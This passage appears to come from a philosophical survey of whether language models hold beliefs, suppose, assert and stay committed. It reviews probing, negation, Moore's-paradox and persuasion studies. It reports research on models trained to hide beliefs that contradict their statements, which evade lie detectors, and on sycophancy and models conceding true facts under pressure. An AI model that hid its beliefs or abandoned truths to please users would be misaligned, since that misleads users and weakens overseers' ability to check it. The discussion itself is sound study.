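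4. Test the probe on statements about a different subject.

If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information that separates the true statements from the false ones. But the model may not use this information, or the probe may be classifying the statements from its own knowledge. It could do that if it could recover the words of a sentence from the activations and had learned enough about the world.

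In an intervention, researchers change the part of the activations that the probe relies on, let the network finish its computation, and see whether the output changes to match. For example, after "I ate these", a model should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change its representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that representation.

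### The Othello board

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods on a small network trained to predict moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Its training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves, even in games whose openings were missing from its training data. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make this study central to their case that language models represent the world.

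Using probes, the researchers could determine from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They then edited the activations to represent a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board. So the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves, and hadn't simply stored the games it had seen.

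Later results are more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested models on Othello, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models that did well on existing tests varied in how coherent their internal representations were. A network might predict legal moves using local rules, each reliable in some positions, without a consistent representation of the whole board.

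Even on its strongest reading, the original study doesn't show that the network has the kind of content that supposition requires. The network represents the board much the way a map represents a town. Each square is black, white or empty, and the researchers didn't test for a way to represent only that a square is not black, or that one of two squares is empty. The study also provides little evidence about supposing. Someone who supposes that a black disc is white still knows that it is black, but when the researchers altered the network's representation of the board, nothing in the experiment required the network to keep track of the actual board.

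### Goldstein and Levinstein's wider case

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main condition of each of several theories of representation. Besides information and use, these conditions are reasoning that follows familiar patterns, an internal structure that mirrors the world, and a history of selection.

Their evidence for structure includes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Patel and Pavlick gave it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples describing where the 1 was. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, GPT-3 could also describe southerly and westerly positions. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta.

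Selection is more controversial. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to evolution, because training keeps whatever network settings reduce prediction errors. Representing some physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training could favour states that track the world. Grindrod doubts that pre-training works this way, because a model could learn to predict text in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But this example shows only that some text can be predicted without tracking a world. Othello moves depend on the state of the board, and a network trained to predict them learned to track it.

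This is a strong case that models have internal states that represent things, though Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether these states amount to beliefs. However, much of the evidence comes from different systems, and researchers have mostly found representations of boards, places and dates. A location is a pair of numbers, which can be wrong but can't be the "if" part of a conditional. Some of the evidence about reasoning is more relevant. Musker and Pavlick, for instance, gave GPT-4 stories that varied an object's shape, original purpose and use, and GPT-4 judged whether it was a mop or a pencil much as people do. But they studied only its answers and were reluctant to conclude that it had an internal causal model.

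### Truth and the word "not"

Truth probes bear more directly on propositions, because only something with propositional content can be true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes also did well on subjects left out of their training, which suggested that they were detecting a general representation of truth.

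Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that these statements included hardly any negations. They rebuilt the probes for a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The ranges below cover the three network layers they examined.

| Statements tested | Accuracy |
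|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts, after training on other subjects without the added negations | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts, after training that also included the original facts and negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a sentence and its negation the same way, so if it was right about 82% of the original facts, it would be right about roughly 18% of their negations. The actual probes did better than that, but still below chance. The extra training raised their scores only slightly above chance, even though the training data now included the original version of every fact.

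So the probes had found something that correlated with truth in the first set of statements but not in statements containing "not". The model may still have had a representation of truth that the probes missed. But the result matters for supposition, because Ana has to be able to suppose that the underpass doesn't flood, and a state that stays much the same when we add "not" can't represent that.

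### Four conditions for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) responds to such failures by proposing four conditions, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

- Accuracy: what we read from the state is mostly correct on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings are roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to logical combinations. If "Paris is in France" gets a high reading, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one.
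- Uniformity: the same method of reading works for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way that one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

They illustrate use with a model that recommends something to carry in the rain. Suppose researchers edit the state representing "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, this is evidence that it was relying on that state.

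Without the other conditions, accuracy and coherence are too weak to distinguish "true" from "true and easy to check online". Researchers can only test facts that people have settled, so both properties will pick out the same test statements, and both behave fairly consistently. Uniformity would help to separate them, but Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against it. The difference in activations between true and false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated.

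Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity partly as a practical matter, because a model that tracked truth differently for every subject would be very hard to interpret. For supposition it is more than practical, because Ana combines what she knows about drains with what she knows about bus routes, and she could hardly do so if those beliefs had no common format. The four conditions concern what a system believes at one time and don't specify how stable its beliefs should be. They also don't require the ability to suppose, so a state could meet all four in a system that could only believe.

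### Newer probes

Work since 2023 has made the failure on negations look less decisive. *Truth is Universal* starts from that failure and proposes a new classifier, which it reports distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. It trains probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tests them on negations of the same statements, using Llama models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. If this is right, the 2023 result may reflect the limits of one early model.

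A probe that handles simple negations is good evidence that activations carry information about whether negated sentences are true. But a probe tested only on sentences like "Paris is not in Italy" can't show that a model has a general NOT, which would also have to work inside conditionals and on other negations.

### Supposed or believed

A model could represent the proposition that the underpass is dry without being able to mark it as a supposition. The closest evidence comes from role-play, in which a model produces claims that it may not accept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to claims that people of an earlier era believed, such as, perhaps, that the Sun goes round the Earth. It also trains a second probe to separate what people of the era believed from what was false by the era's standards. The two kinds of probe rely on almost unrelated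 features.

That suggests that models' activations distinguish what a character would accept from what is true. Someone who supposes something needs a distinction like this, but they also have to draw conclusions within the supposition and keep them separate from their beliefs. These probes don't test whether models can do that. According to the paper, a truth probe may also respond to how likely or coherent a statement sounds. This is a particular problem here because false claims that people once believed tend to sound plausible.

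In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested whether lie detectors could tell what a model believes when it says the opposite. When prompts led models to lie, detectors generally worked better on more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. On these models, every detector that used activations or word probabilities was much less accurate. A detector that used the written reasoning still scored 0.82 (guessing would score 0.5), but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

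Supposing creates the same difficulty for a probe as lying does, because someone working through a supposition also says things she doesn't believe. If a probe can't separate the claims in a model's output from the model's beliefs, we can't rely on the probe to separate a supposition from a belief.

Chalmers has proposed a research programme, "propositional interpretability", that would address this directly. It aims to explain what AI systems do in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of those attitudes. A log of Ana's deliberation might record that she supposes that she takes the bus, believes that the underpass floods, and concludes that she would be late. Truth probes fall well short of this, because a researcher has to choose the proposition in advance and the probe returns a single number, with no separate reading for supposition. The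 programme describes the evidence we would need, but it doesn't show that models have the attitudes.

In a more modest experiment, researchers could tell a model that the underpass has flooded, ask it to suppose that the underpass is dry, and look for separate states that represent the fact and the supposition. They could then edit the state for the supposition. If the model has the kind of content that supposition needs, its conclusions about the imagined journey should change, while its answers about the real underpass stay the same. If both changed, the model would merely have replaced one representation of the world with another, as the Othello network may have done when researchers edited its representation of the board.

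## Can a language model take on a commitment?

Wilma asks a chatbot why her dishwasher leaks, and it outputs "The door seal has worn out." Even if this sentence is meaningful and could be false, it may not commit anyone to anything. If Fred read the same words aloud from a card, Wilma couldn't fairly ask him to defend them. Poibeau similarly argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer to the right things and still produce false or unstable claims, so we also need to ask about assertion, commitment and accountability.

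If Fred made the claim in his own voice, he would have to defend it or take it back. When Wilma asks a chatbot for a reason, its output will contain one, and when she objects, the output will often contain an apology. Philosophers disagree about whether producing these words means that anything has taken on a commitment.

### Following a rule

Much of the case against language models taking on commitments comes from philosophers who share Brandom's view that to claim something is to become answerable for it. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* makes one such argument, which Sambrotta (2026) sets out and defends in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*.

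As Sambrotta presents it, the argument depends on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits one. A river always runs downhill, but it isn't following a rule, because it can't make a mistake about which way is down. Brandom rejects "regularism", the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly, because it removes the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. According to the article, language models are like the river in that their outputs fit the patterns of good inference, but nothing in the models responds to those patterns as standards.

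The article supports this by comparing how children and models learn. When a child calls a fox a dog and her father corrects her, he treats her as having made a claim that she now has to put right. Developers train a model by making some sequences of words more likely and others less likely. Later training on human feedback adds a kind of correction, but on this view the model still learns only statistical norms about which words go together, so its outputs simulate assertions.

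Reto Gubelmann's *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024) states a similar conclusion in its title, though "for now" leaves room for future systems. Tiehen also denies that models perform speech acts, but bases this on gaps in their understanding of causes.

The argument in Sambrotta's commentary combines two claims that we should assess separately. One is that models learn only which words go together. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that counts against this, in which researchers trained models only on text where every verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. So a system can learn something more abstract from text than which words tend to appear next to each other.

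The other claim is that no pattern of behaviour, however abstract, amounts to being answerable. This applies to brains as well as statistical models, since a complete description of the patterns in Fred's brain wouldn't include what he owes Wilma. On Brandom's view, Fred owes her a reason because he belongs to a practice in which people hold each other to what they say. So we have to ask whether a model could belong to such a practice, and we can't settle that by looking at how it computes its next word.

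### Answers and sanctions

Cappelen and Dever, whose account of reference does not require intentions, also defend the much bolder view that language models have attitudes such as understanding and belief. They observe that models answer questions, and argue that answering a question presupposes such attitudes.

But "answer" also has a weak sense, in which the back of a maths textbook answers the questions at the front and a calculator answers "What is 7 × 8?" If models answer questions only in this sense, we can't infer that they have attitudes. If Cappelen and Dever mean the sense in which a teacher answers, a sceptic will deny that models do it, but would then have to explain why a system that handles follow-up questions and objections is more like the textbook than the teacher. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that models have attitudes, which are commitments in the psychological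 sense. To show that they also have obligations, we would need something like Liberman's view of promises, on which a person who publicly expresses a state takes on the commitments that go with it.

Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) takes an inferentialist approach to language models and argues that sapience, the ability to understand concepts and reason with them, doesn't require sentience, the kind of awareness that animals have. Many philosophers think it does, which would exclude any system that feels nothing. Sambrotta replies that a system without feelings might still have to be accountable to count as reasoning, and that today's models aren't accountable. Feelings may also matter for accountability, since a penalty has to be bad for whoever receives it.

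Arai and Tsugawa think that models already receive penalties, during training. Developers use people's rankings of responses to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score r. For each pair of responses, training tries to reduce this quantity:

−ln σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is 0.69 if the two responses get the same score and 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction, which in Brandom's theory is how a community enforces its norms. On their view, people and chatbots together establish which outputs are correct. They extend this view to training in which models evaluate each other's responses with no people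 present.

But the formula contains only what the raters preferred, not whether they were right to prefer it. If raters consistently preferred flattering mistakes, training would reward those mistakes. Arai and Tsugawa themselves point out that a model would probably learn to give unethical responses if raters kept marking down its ethical ones. Brandom rejected regularism because of this same gap between what people do and what they ought to do.

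They answer by distinguishing two points of view. People inside a practice treat its norms as binding, while an outsider can describe the same practice as a set of dispositions. This may explain how norms can exist in a physical world, but it doesn't show that the model is inside the practice. Members of a tennis club have norms and regularly adjust the ball machine, but that doesn't make the machine a member. Arai and Tsugawa leave open on what grounds a language model could count as a rational agent, and whether models distinguish assertions from other speech acts in the way Brandom's theory presupposes.

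### Taking a claim back

If a model took on commitments, we would expect it to withdraw claims it could no longer defend. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) looked for this in a single exchange with Claude Sonnet from November 2025. He first asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude recommended regulation instead of a ban, partly because AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort".

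In his second prompt, he asked the model to reconsider the question in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The new answer used these terms but kept the same policy, on the grounds that we regulate social media and dating apps rather than ban them. In his third prompt, he stipulated that long-term studies show that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health, and asked whether this conflicted with the earlier claim about comfort and should change the policy.

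The output included an acknowledgment of a conflict and the judgment that a ban was "more defensible" if the harms were severe and widespread, but no plain statement that the earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model describes how a rational speaker would revise a claim without revising its own claim.

This is thin evidence, as Muhammad partly recognises. It comes from three prompts, none of which told the model to withdraw anything. The finding also doesn't clearly contradict the original claim, because something can comfort many lonely people and still make them lonelier in the long run. Muhammad also made the finding up, and someone asked to suppose that the studies came out badly should say what would follow if they had, rather than announce that she was wrong. The hedging that Muhammad counts against the model is therefore what a good counterfactual reasoner should do,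 unless the prompt clearly presented the studies as real.

A clean withdrawal wouldn't have proved much either, since a model that gives up claims whenever a user objects will also give up true ones. Muhammad's better point is about what happens afterwards. He accepts that people hedge and forget what they said. But Wilma can go back to Fred next week, remind him of his claim about the seal, and expect him to stick to any correction he makes. Muhammad thinks the exchange doesn't bind Claude in any comparable sense, and that readers supply most of the continuity themselves.

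### Who would owe Wilma an explanation?

Suppose Wilma buys a new seal and the dishwasher still leaks. If she returns to the same conversation and complains, the instance will probably produce a correction, because her complaint is now part of its context. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. When told that the capital is Canberra, it apologises and gives the right answer, but it might name Sydney again in a new conversation. Leighton calls this "norm-sensitivity", meaning the system adjusts its output to fit norms. He contrasts it with "norm-responsibility", which requires a speaker to recognise a claim as its own and to be accountable for it.

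An instance's short life doesn't by itself prevent it from having commitments. If a stranger on a train tells you that the next stop is yours, you can ask how he knows, even if you will never see him again. So an instance might hold a commitment for as long as a conversation lasts. Leighton doesn't think saved transcripts would be enough to extend the commitment beyond that, because the system would also have to treat what it retrieved as binding. People rely on diaries too, but Fred reads his as a record of what he himself promised. An instance might treat an old transcript as if it came from somebody else's conversation.

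Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a commitment is more than a disposition. Someone can be committed to doing more about climate change while doing too little, as long as she accepts criticism and tries to do better. A disposition to acquire a disposition isn't enough either, since a person who is liable to become addicted to social media isn't thereby committed to scrolling. It is hard to know how we would detect the difference between a commitment and a disposition.

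Fleig-Goldstein doesn't expect researchers to be able to read beliefs off a model's internal states any time soon, so he proposes a behavioural test. A system has a commitment if, when its own limits change, it changes its strategy to keep performing as well as its resources allow. For example, a tired proofreader who cares about accuracy might start reading each line twice. To test an assistant, we could shorten its context window and see whether it starts to keep notes. Passing would be good evidence that a system has an aim and sticks to it. It is less clear that passing would show the system owes anybody anything, since a burglar who works more slowly when tired would also pass.

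The model keeps no trace of Wilma's conversation, so it is a poor candidate for owing her an explanation. Developers can retrain it or withdraw it from use, but as Fleig-Goldstein says of a faulty thermostat, the fitting response to a malfunction is repair rather than condemnation.

Personas are more promising in one respect, because they have reputations. If the Assistant's advice keeps proving wrong, Wilma and her friends will stop trusting it, much as they would stop trusting Fred. But the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. An actor who plays a doctor and says "You have six weeks to live" hasn't made a diagnosis. Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If we rerun its final turn, it may name a different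 object that also fits all its earlier answers.

This shows that saying "I've thought of something" doesn't guarantee the matching psychological state, but the speaker may still have made a social commitment. Fred could cheat in the same way, and Wilma would be entitled to complain because he had told her that he was thinking of something. Role play doesn't always cancel responsibility either. A call-centre worker who uses a false name and reads from a script can still commit her employer by what she says about a refund.

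In that example, the commitment seems to belong to the company. If a shop's chatbot tells Wilma that the warranty covers the seal, she has a good case for holding the shop to it, because the shop uses the chatbot to deal with customers on its behalf. Some philosophers call this proxy assertion, in which the system produces the words and someone else makes the claim. According to Sambrotta, *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* rejects this as a general account because in most conversations with chatbots nobody in particular is responsible for the content. When Wilma asks a general-purpose chatbot about her leak, nobody at its developer has a view about her door seal. The developer might still be to blame for selling an unreliable product, as the maker of a faulty thermometer might be, but it would not have made the claim.

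Leighton assigns responsibility to developers, deployers and users, and it is easier to see how they could bear the consequences of a mistake. But this doesn't help someone who argues that models can deliberate. If counterfactual reasoning requires social commitments, the reasoner needs them, and the model is working through Wilma's options, not the shop. So in the social sense of commitment, step 3 of the argument is plausible for today's systems. Step 2 remains the weak point, since comparing options doesn't seem to require social commitments.

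### Halfway to assertion

Several philosophers look for a description between "the model asserted it" and "nobody said anything". In *Chatting with Bots* (2026), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose "proto-assertion". They hold that the ability to assert comes in degrees and that chatbots are somewhere in the middle, like children at an early stage of learning to talk. This fits how we gradually start holding two-year-olds to what they say. According to Sambrotta's summary, *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* objects that a child partly grasps the norms of inference, whereas a model responds to norms of an entirely different kind.

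Another proposal is that conversations with chatbots involve make-believe. Someone who says a town is on the heel of Italy's boot uses a harmless pretence to convey a real location. Similarly, Wilma might treat a chatbot's output as if somebody had told her about the seal, and learn something true about her dishwasher. This explains why chatbots can be useful sources even if they assert nothing. The proposal is less convincing for users who sincerely believe the chatbot is telling them something, since they don't seem to be pretending.

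Sambrotta thinks that a language model's outputs are "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but lack the commitments because there is no agent to undertake them. A child who pronounces two friends married is a similar case. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn also doubt that output alone can show that a system asserts things. They emphasise whether the output functions to describe the world and whether its source is open to sanction. Sambrotta accepts both requirements but thinks that a system could meet them without responding to norms of inference.

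Sambrotta's label is justified only if there is no agent, so it can't be used to support the claim that there is none. The disagreement over proto-assertion is easier to resolve, because Williams and Bayne's comparison with children depends on whether models have at least a partial grasp of what asserting something requires, and researchers can test that.

### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a person who asserts something presents herself as believing it, and the second half of the sentence then denies that she does. "It's raining, but Fred doesn't believe that it is" sounds fine. To see what is wrong with Moore's sentence, we have to consider what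 a speaker does by asserting it as well as what it means.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models with sentences of this kind. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each one with and without written reasoning. They started from 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings:

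- "but I don't believe that" (Moore's kind of sentence)
- "but that's okay" (a coherent sentence)
- "but it isn't" (a contradiction)

The prompt asked the model to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and to judge whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with Moore's sentences in between. Only Haiku with reasoning departed from this order, which is also how people rank the sentences. Rewording the second half of the sentence, or putting other material before it, didn't make any family of models more likely to accept it, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

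Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." The sentence now makes sense because Robin isn't vouching for the first half.

The experiment had two controls, in case the models had become more lenient about anything said in a classroom. One was the coherent sentence, and the other was "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half wasn't on the worksheet.

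| What Robin says | Change in acceptance, with reasoning | Change in acceptance, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read aloud | +53 points | +40 points |
| Coherent sentence | +6 points | +15 points |
| Moore's sentence, nothing read aloud | −4 points | +10 points |

Most of the models therefore distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it out. This is evidence of the partial grasp that Williams and Bayne's comparison requires. But the models might have learned the distinction from philosophers' discussions of Moore's paradox, which also cover reading aloud. When the Qwen models and Haiku wrote out their reasoning, they mentioned Moore in more than 89% of cases.

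### Speakers and listeners

To find out whether the models were reasoning about Robin or recalling a rule, Zheng and colleagues used a theory of how listeners interpret speakers. According to this theory, a listener works backwards from what somebody said to the situations that might have led her to say it:

L(situation | words) ∝ P(situation) × S(words | situation)

P is how likely the situation was to begin with, S is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say those words, and L is how likely the situation is once the listener has heard them.

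The experiment used 12 situations. In one, Robin has no evidence about the gate and no opinion. In another, she has seen good evidence but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, like someone who has read the safety report on a glass walkway and still expects it to break. For each situation, the models rated how likely Robin was to say that the gate was closed, to say that it wasn't, to say that she didn't know, or to say Moore's sentence. These ratings made up each model's "speaker". Its "listener" came from separate ratings of how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said.

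None of the speakers treated Moore's sentence as a real possibility when Robin had no evidence and no opinion. In the case like the walkway, most speakers also ruled it out and predicted that Robin would state her belief, even though it went against her evidence. Yet the listeners often treated that same case as a plausible explanation for her saying Moore's sentence. Listeners still allowed 2% to 34% of the situations that the same model's speaker had ruled out, depending on the family. With reasoning, this rose to between 27% and 58%. Speaker and listener matched in every situation in only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

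Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,741 pieces of written reasoning. When the prompt gave no background, 70% cited the paradox or a rule about assertion and rejected the sentence. When the background made the sentence acceptable, most reinterpreted it, for example by treating the first half as a report of Robin's notes. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was in a position to assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

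The written reasoning fits this conclusion, though as Zheng and colleagues point out, it may not reflect how the models reach their judgements. The mismatch between speakers and listeners is weaker evidence than it seems. They treated a sentence as ruled out if its probability clearly fell below a cut-off of between 4% and 15%, depending on the model. But an unlikely remark can have an obvious explanation. Suppose that Robin would say Moore's sentence 2% of the time in the walkway case and 0.1% of the time in each of the other 11 situations. If all 12 are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears the sentence should put the chance of the walkway case at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.011), or about 65%. Zheng and colleagues would count this as a mismatch, even though the listener's judgement follows exactly from how often Robin would say the sentence in each situation.

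The study also didn't compare the speaker and listener ratings with people's, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent. It covered mostly small models, so we don't know how larger ones would do either.

A more basic limit is that the models never asserted anything themselves in these tests. Even as "speakers", they predicted what Robin would say. An anthropologist can know exactly which words bind two families to a marriage without being able to perform one. So a model's match, whether perfect or poor, doesn't show whether it can take on commitments. A five-year-old would probably do badly on the ratings, but if she tells her mother that the gate is closed, she is answerable for that.

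The same sentences could help test how a model handles supposition, since supposing something doesn't commit a speaker to believing it. As Zheng and colleagues note, one can suppose that it is raining and that one doesn't believe it. Ana can suppose that the underpass has flooded and that she doesn't believe it has, and conclude that she would take the bus and be late. A model that relied on a rule that such sentences are absurd might object to the supposition. To reach Ana's conclusion, it would have to infer from the flood that the bus would be late, and from her not believing in the flood that she would take the bus anyway.

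## How stable are the beliefs language models express?

A language model might have standing beliefs even if nobody can hold it to what it outputs. One answer can't reveal such a belief, so researchers have to ask again later in the same conversation, in different words, or in a new conversation. They can also argue with the model to see what it takes to change its answer. A changed answer counts against a standing belief only if the model had no good reason, such as new evidence, to change it.

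### Five facts under pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Anna Sokol, Marianna Ganapini and Nitesh Chawla tried to talk models out of five facts that hardly anyone doubts: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution happened, that astronauts landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose these facts because they are central, meaning that if you gave one up, you would have to revise many other beliefs. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4, for example, would mean rethinking everything you have ever counted. You can be certain of something that isn't central, such as what you had for breakfast, because you would have little else to revise if you were wrong. The fact about Madrid is the least central of the five.

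Sokol and her colleagues expected a central belief to survive an argument that its holder can't answer. Someone who loses a debate about whether we can know anything usually goes on believing that the Earth is round. They used four kinds of pressure:

- doubts about whether the model knows anything, since it learned from text it can't check
- appeals to friendship and trust
- attempts to build on small admissions the model had already made
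- criticism of how the model argued, rather than of what it claimed

None of these offered any evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Madrid. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it expressed uncertainty while still affirming that the Earth is round.

The first eight models, tested in October 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight firmly rejected the false claims at first but eventually accepted them, typically within three to eight turns. Appeals to the user's relationship with the model were enough. For example, Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other.

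In February 2026, Sokol and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight successor models. Some, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted the appeals to friendship, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But they conceded that they couldn't independently check what they had learned in training, and then extended this general doubt to particular facts. The most resistant models gave in only after the user criticised how they argued.

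This shows that a determined user could get the models to give way, but not how easily. Each model faced each false claim in five new conversations, and was counted as giving way if it did so in any of them. Sokol and colleagues don't report how often models gave way, or how often they endorsed the falsehood rather than suspending judgement. The paper also gives two accounts of the procedure. In one, a conversation stopped as soon as the model gave way, while in the other it continued for 20 turns regardless. The difference matters because a model that soon went back to saying the Earth is round would have a firmer belief than one that never did. Sokol and colleagues limit their conclusion to these five facts and these kinds of pressure, and leave open whether models have other core beliefs.

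It is also unclear whether a model that gives way has dropped any belief. After GPT-4o output "The Earth is flat," it described ships fading into the haze instead of dipping below the horizon, and a sun circling overhead. Someone who merely supposed that the Earth was flat might say the same. The prompts asked for sincere acceptance, and Sokol and colleagues didn't count answers that were openly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model might pretend without saying so.

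One way to check would be to ask the same instance for help with something else, such as finding the shortest flight from Chile to Australia. If it described a route near Antarctica, it would still be relying on the Earth being round. The instance might have learned the route as a separate fact, but we would learn more from this test than from further argument about the Earth's shape.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

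On questions without an agreed answer, models' stated views can shift a great deal without any such campaign. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions before and after a task. In some tests, another model debated the model or tried to persuade it for ten rounds, on moral dilemmas or on requests that one model would accept and another refuse. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and the questions were about issues such as gun control.

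| Model | Answers changed after debate | After persuasion using information | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% |

Grok 4, which took part only in the tests without an opponent, changed 27.2% of its answers after reading. When models did their own web research, they changed fewer, between 1.7% and 10.8%.

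The debates gave the models reasons, and a person can reasonably change her mind about a moral dilemma when she hears a good argument. But someone who reversed more than half of her answers after ten rounds of debate would seem to have had few firm views at the start.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a view, much as booking a vegan restaurant might suggest support for veganism. After debates, GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases, so its behavior changed as well as its stated views. Claude 4 Sonnet's choices shifted in 40.0% of cases, although its stated views had changed in only 24.9%. If a single belief produced both, we might expect the two figures to be closer, though a task can also raise considerations that a direct question doesn't.

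*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user regardless of what is true. According to Sokol and colleagues, a group led by Mrinank Sharma found it to be widespread in models trained on human feedback, probably because raters preferred agreement. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests for it turn by turn in 300 conversations with ten models. The model kept the same position for all five turns in only 31.5% of them. The most common change was from neutral to agreeing with the claim under discussion (76 cases), followed by neutral to disagreeing (63 cases).

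The paper describes models as starting balanced and drifting towards the user's side, but many of them had started without a position, and moving from neutral to an opinion is different from abandoning one. The models also drifted less when the user argued indirectly than when the user asked for their opinion. This is because they tended to concede the user's points in the first turn when the argument was indirect. Measuring changes within a conversation can therefore make the most agreeable models look stable.

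Models respond to disagreement differently. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), pairs of models discussed a topic, and each rated its own position from 1 to 5 after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral, whether the researchers had told them to support or oppose the claim. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. When the models had no assigned side, each settled at a characteristic level and did not become increasingly extreme. This suggests that the models had default positions, although some moved away from an assigned position more readily than others.

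### Think of a number

Training shapes the weights that produce a model's views on evolution, so the model can recompute those views at every turn. The weights don't record a choice the model makes during a conversation, so it can't recompute that choice in the same way. Guessing games test whether such a choice persists when the model doesn't write it down.

The idea goes back to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), who used the game of twenty questions in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* to show that a chatbot may have no object in mind. They suggested thinking of every object that fits the chatbot's answers as still possible, with each new answer ruling some out. They also noted that this is easily fixed by letting the chatbot write the object in a note that the user can't see.

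Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the observation into a numerical test. Suppose a host thinks of a number from 1 to 10 and answers honestly. We play many separate games and ask about only one number in each. The proportion of yeses to "Is it 3?" should match the proportion of games in which the host chose 3. Since the host chooses exactly one number per game, the proportions for all ten numbers should add up to 1:

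P(yes to "Is it 1?") + P(yes to "Is it 2?") + … + P(yes to "Is it 10?") = 1

They asked 17 models, released between 2024 and April 2025, about each number 200 times. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05. These models almost always said no, whichever number they were asked about, as if they had thought of a number outside the ten. Models said yes most often to seven, which is also a favourite when people pick a number.

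One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the 1 expected of a model that has chosen a number, but its total was 2.18 with only three numbers to choose from and 0.005 with forty. Even a total of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number, because a program that said yes at random one time in ten would get the same total. The test can therefore show only that a model hasn't chosen a number.

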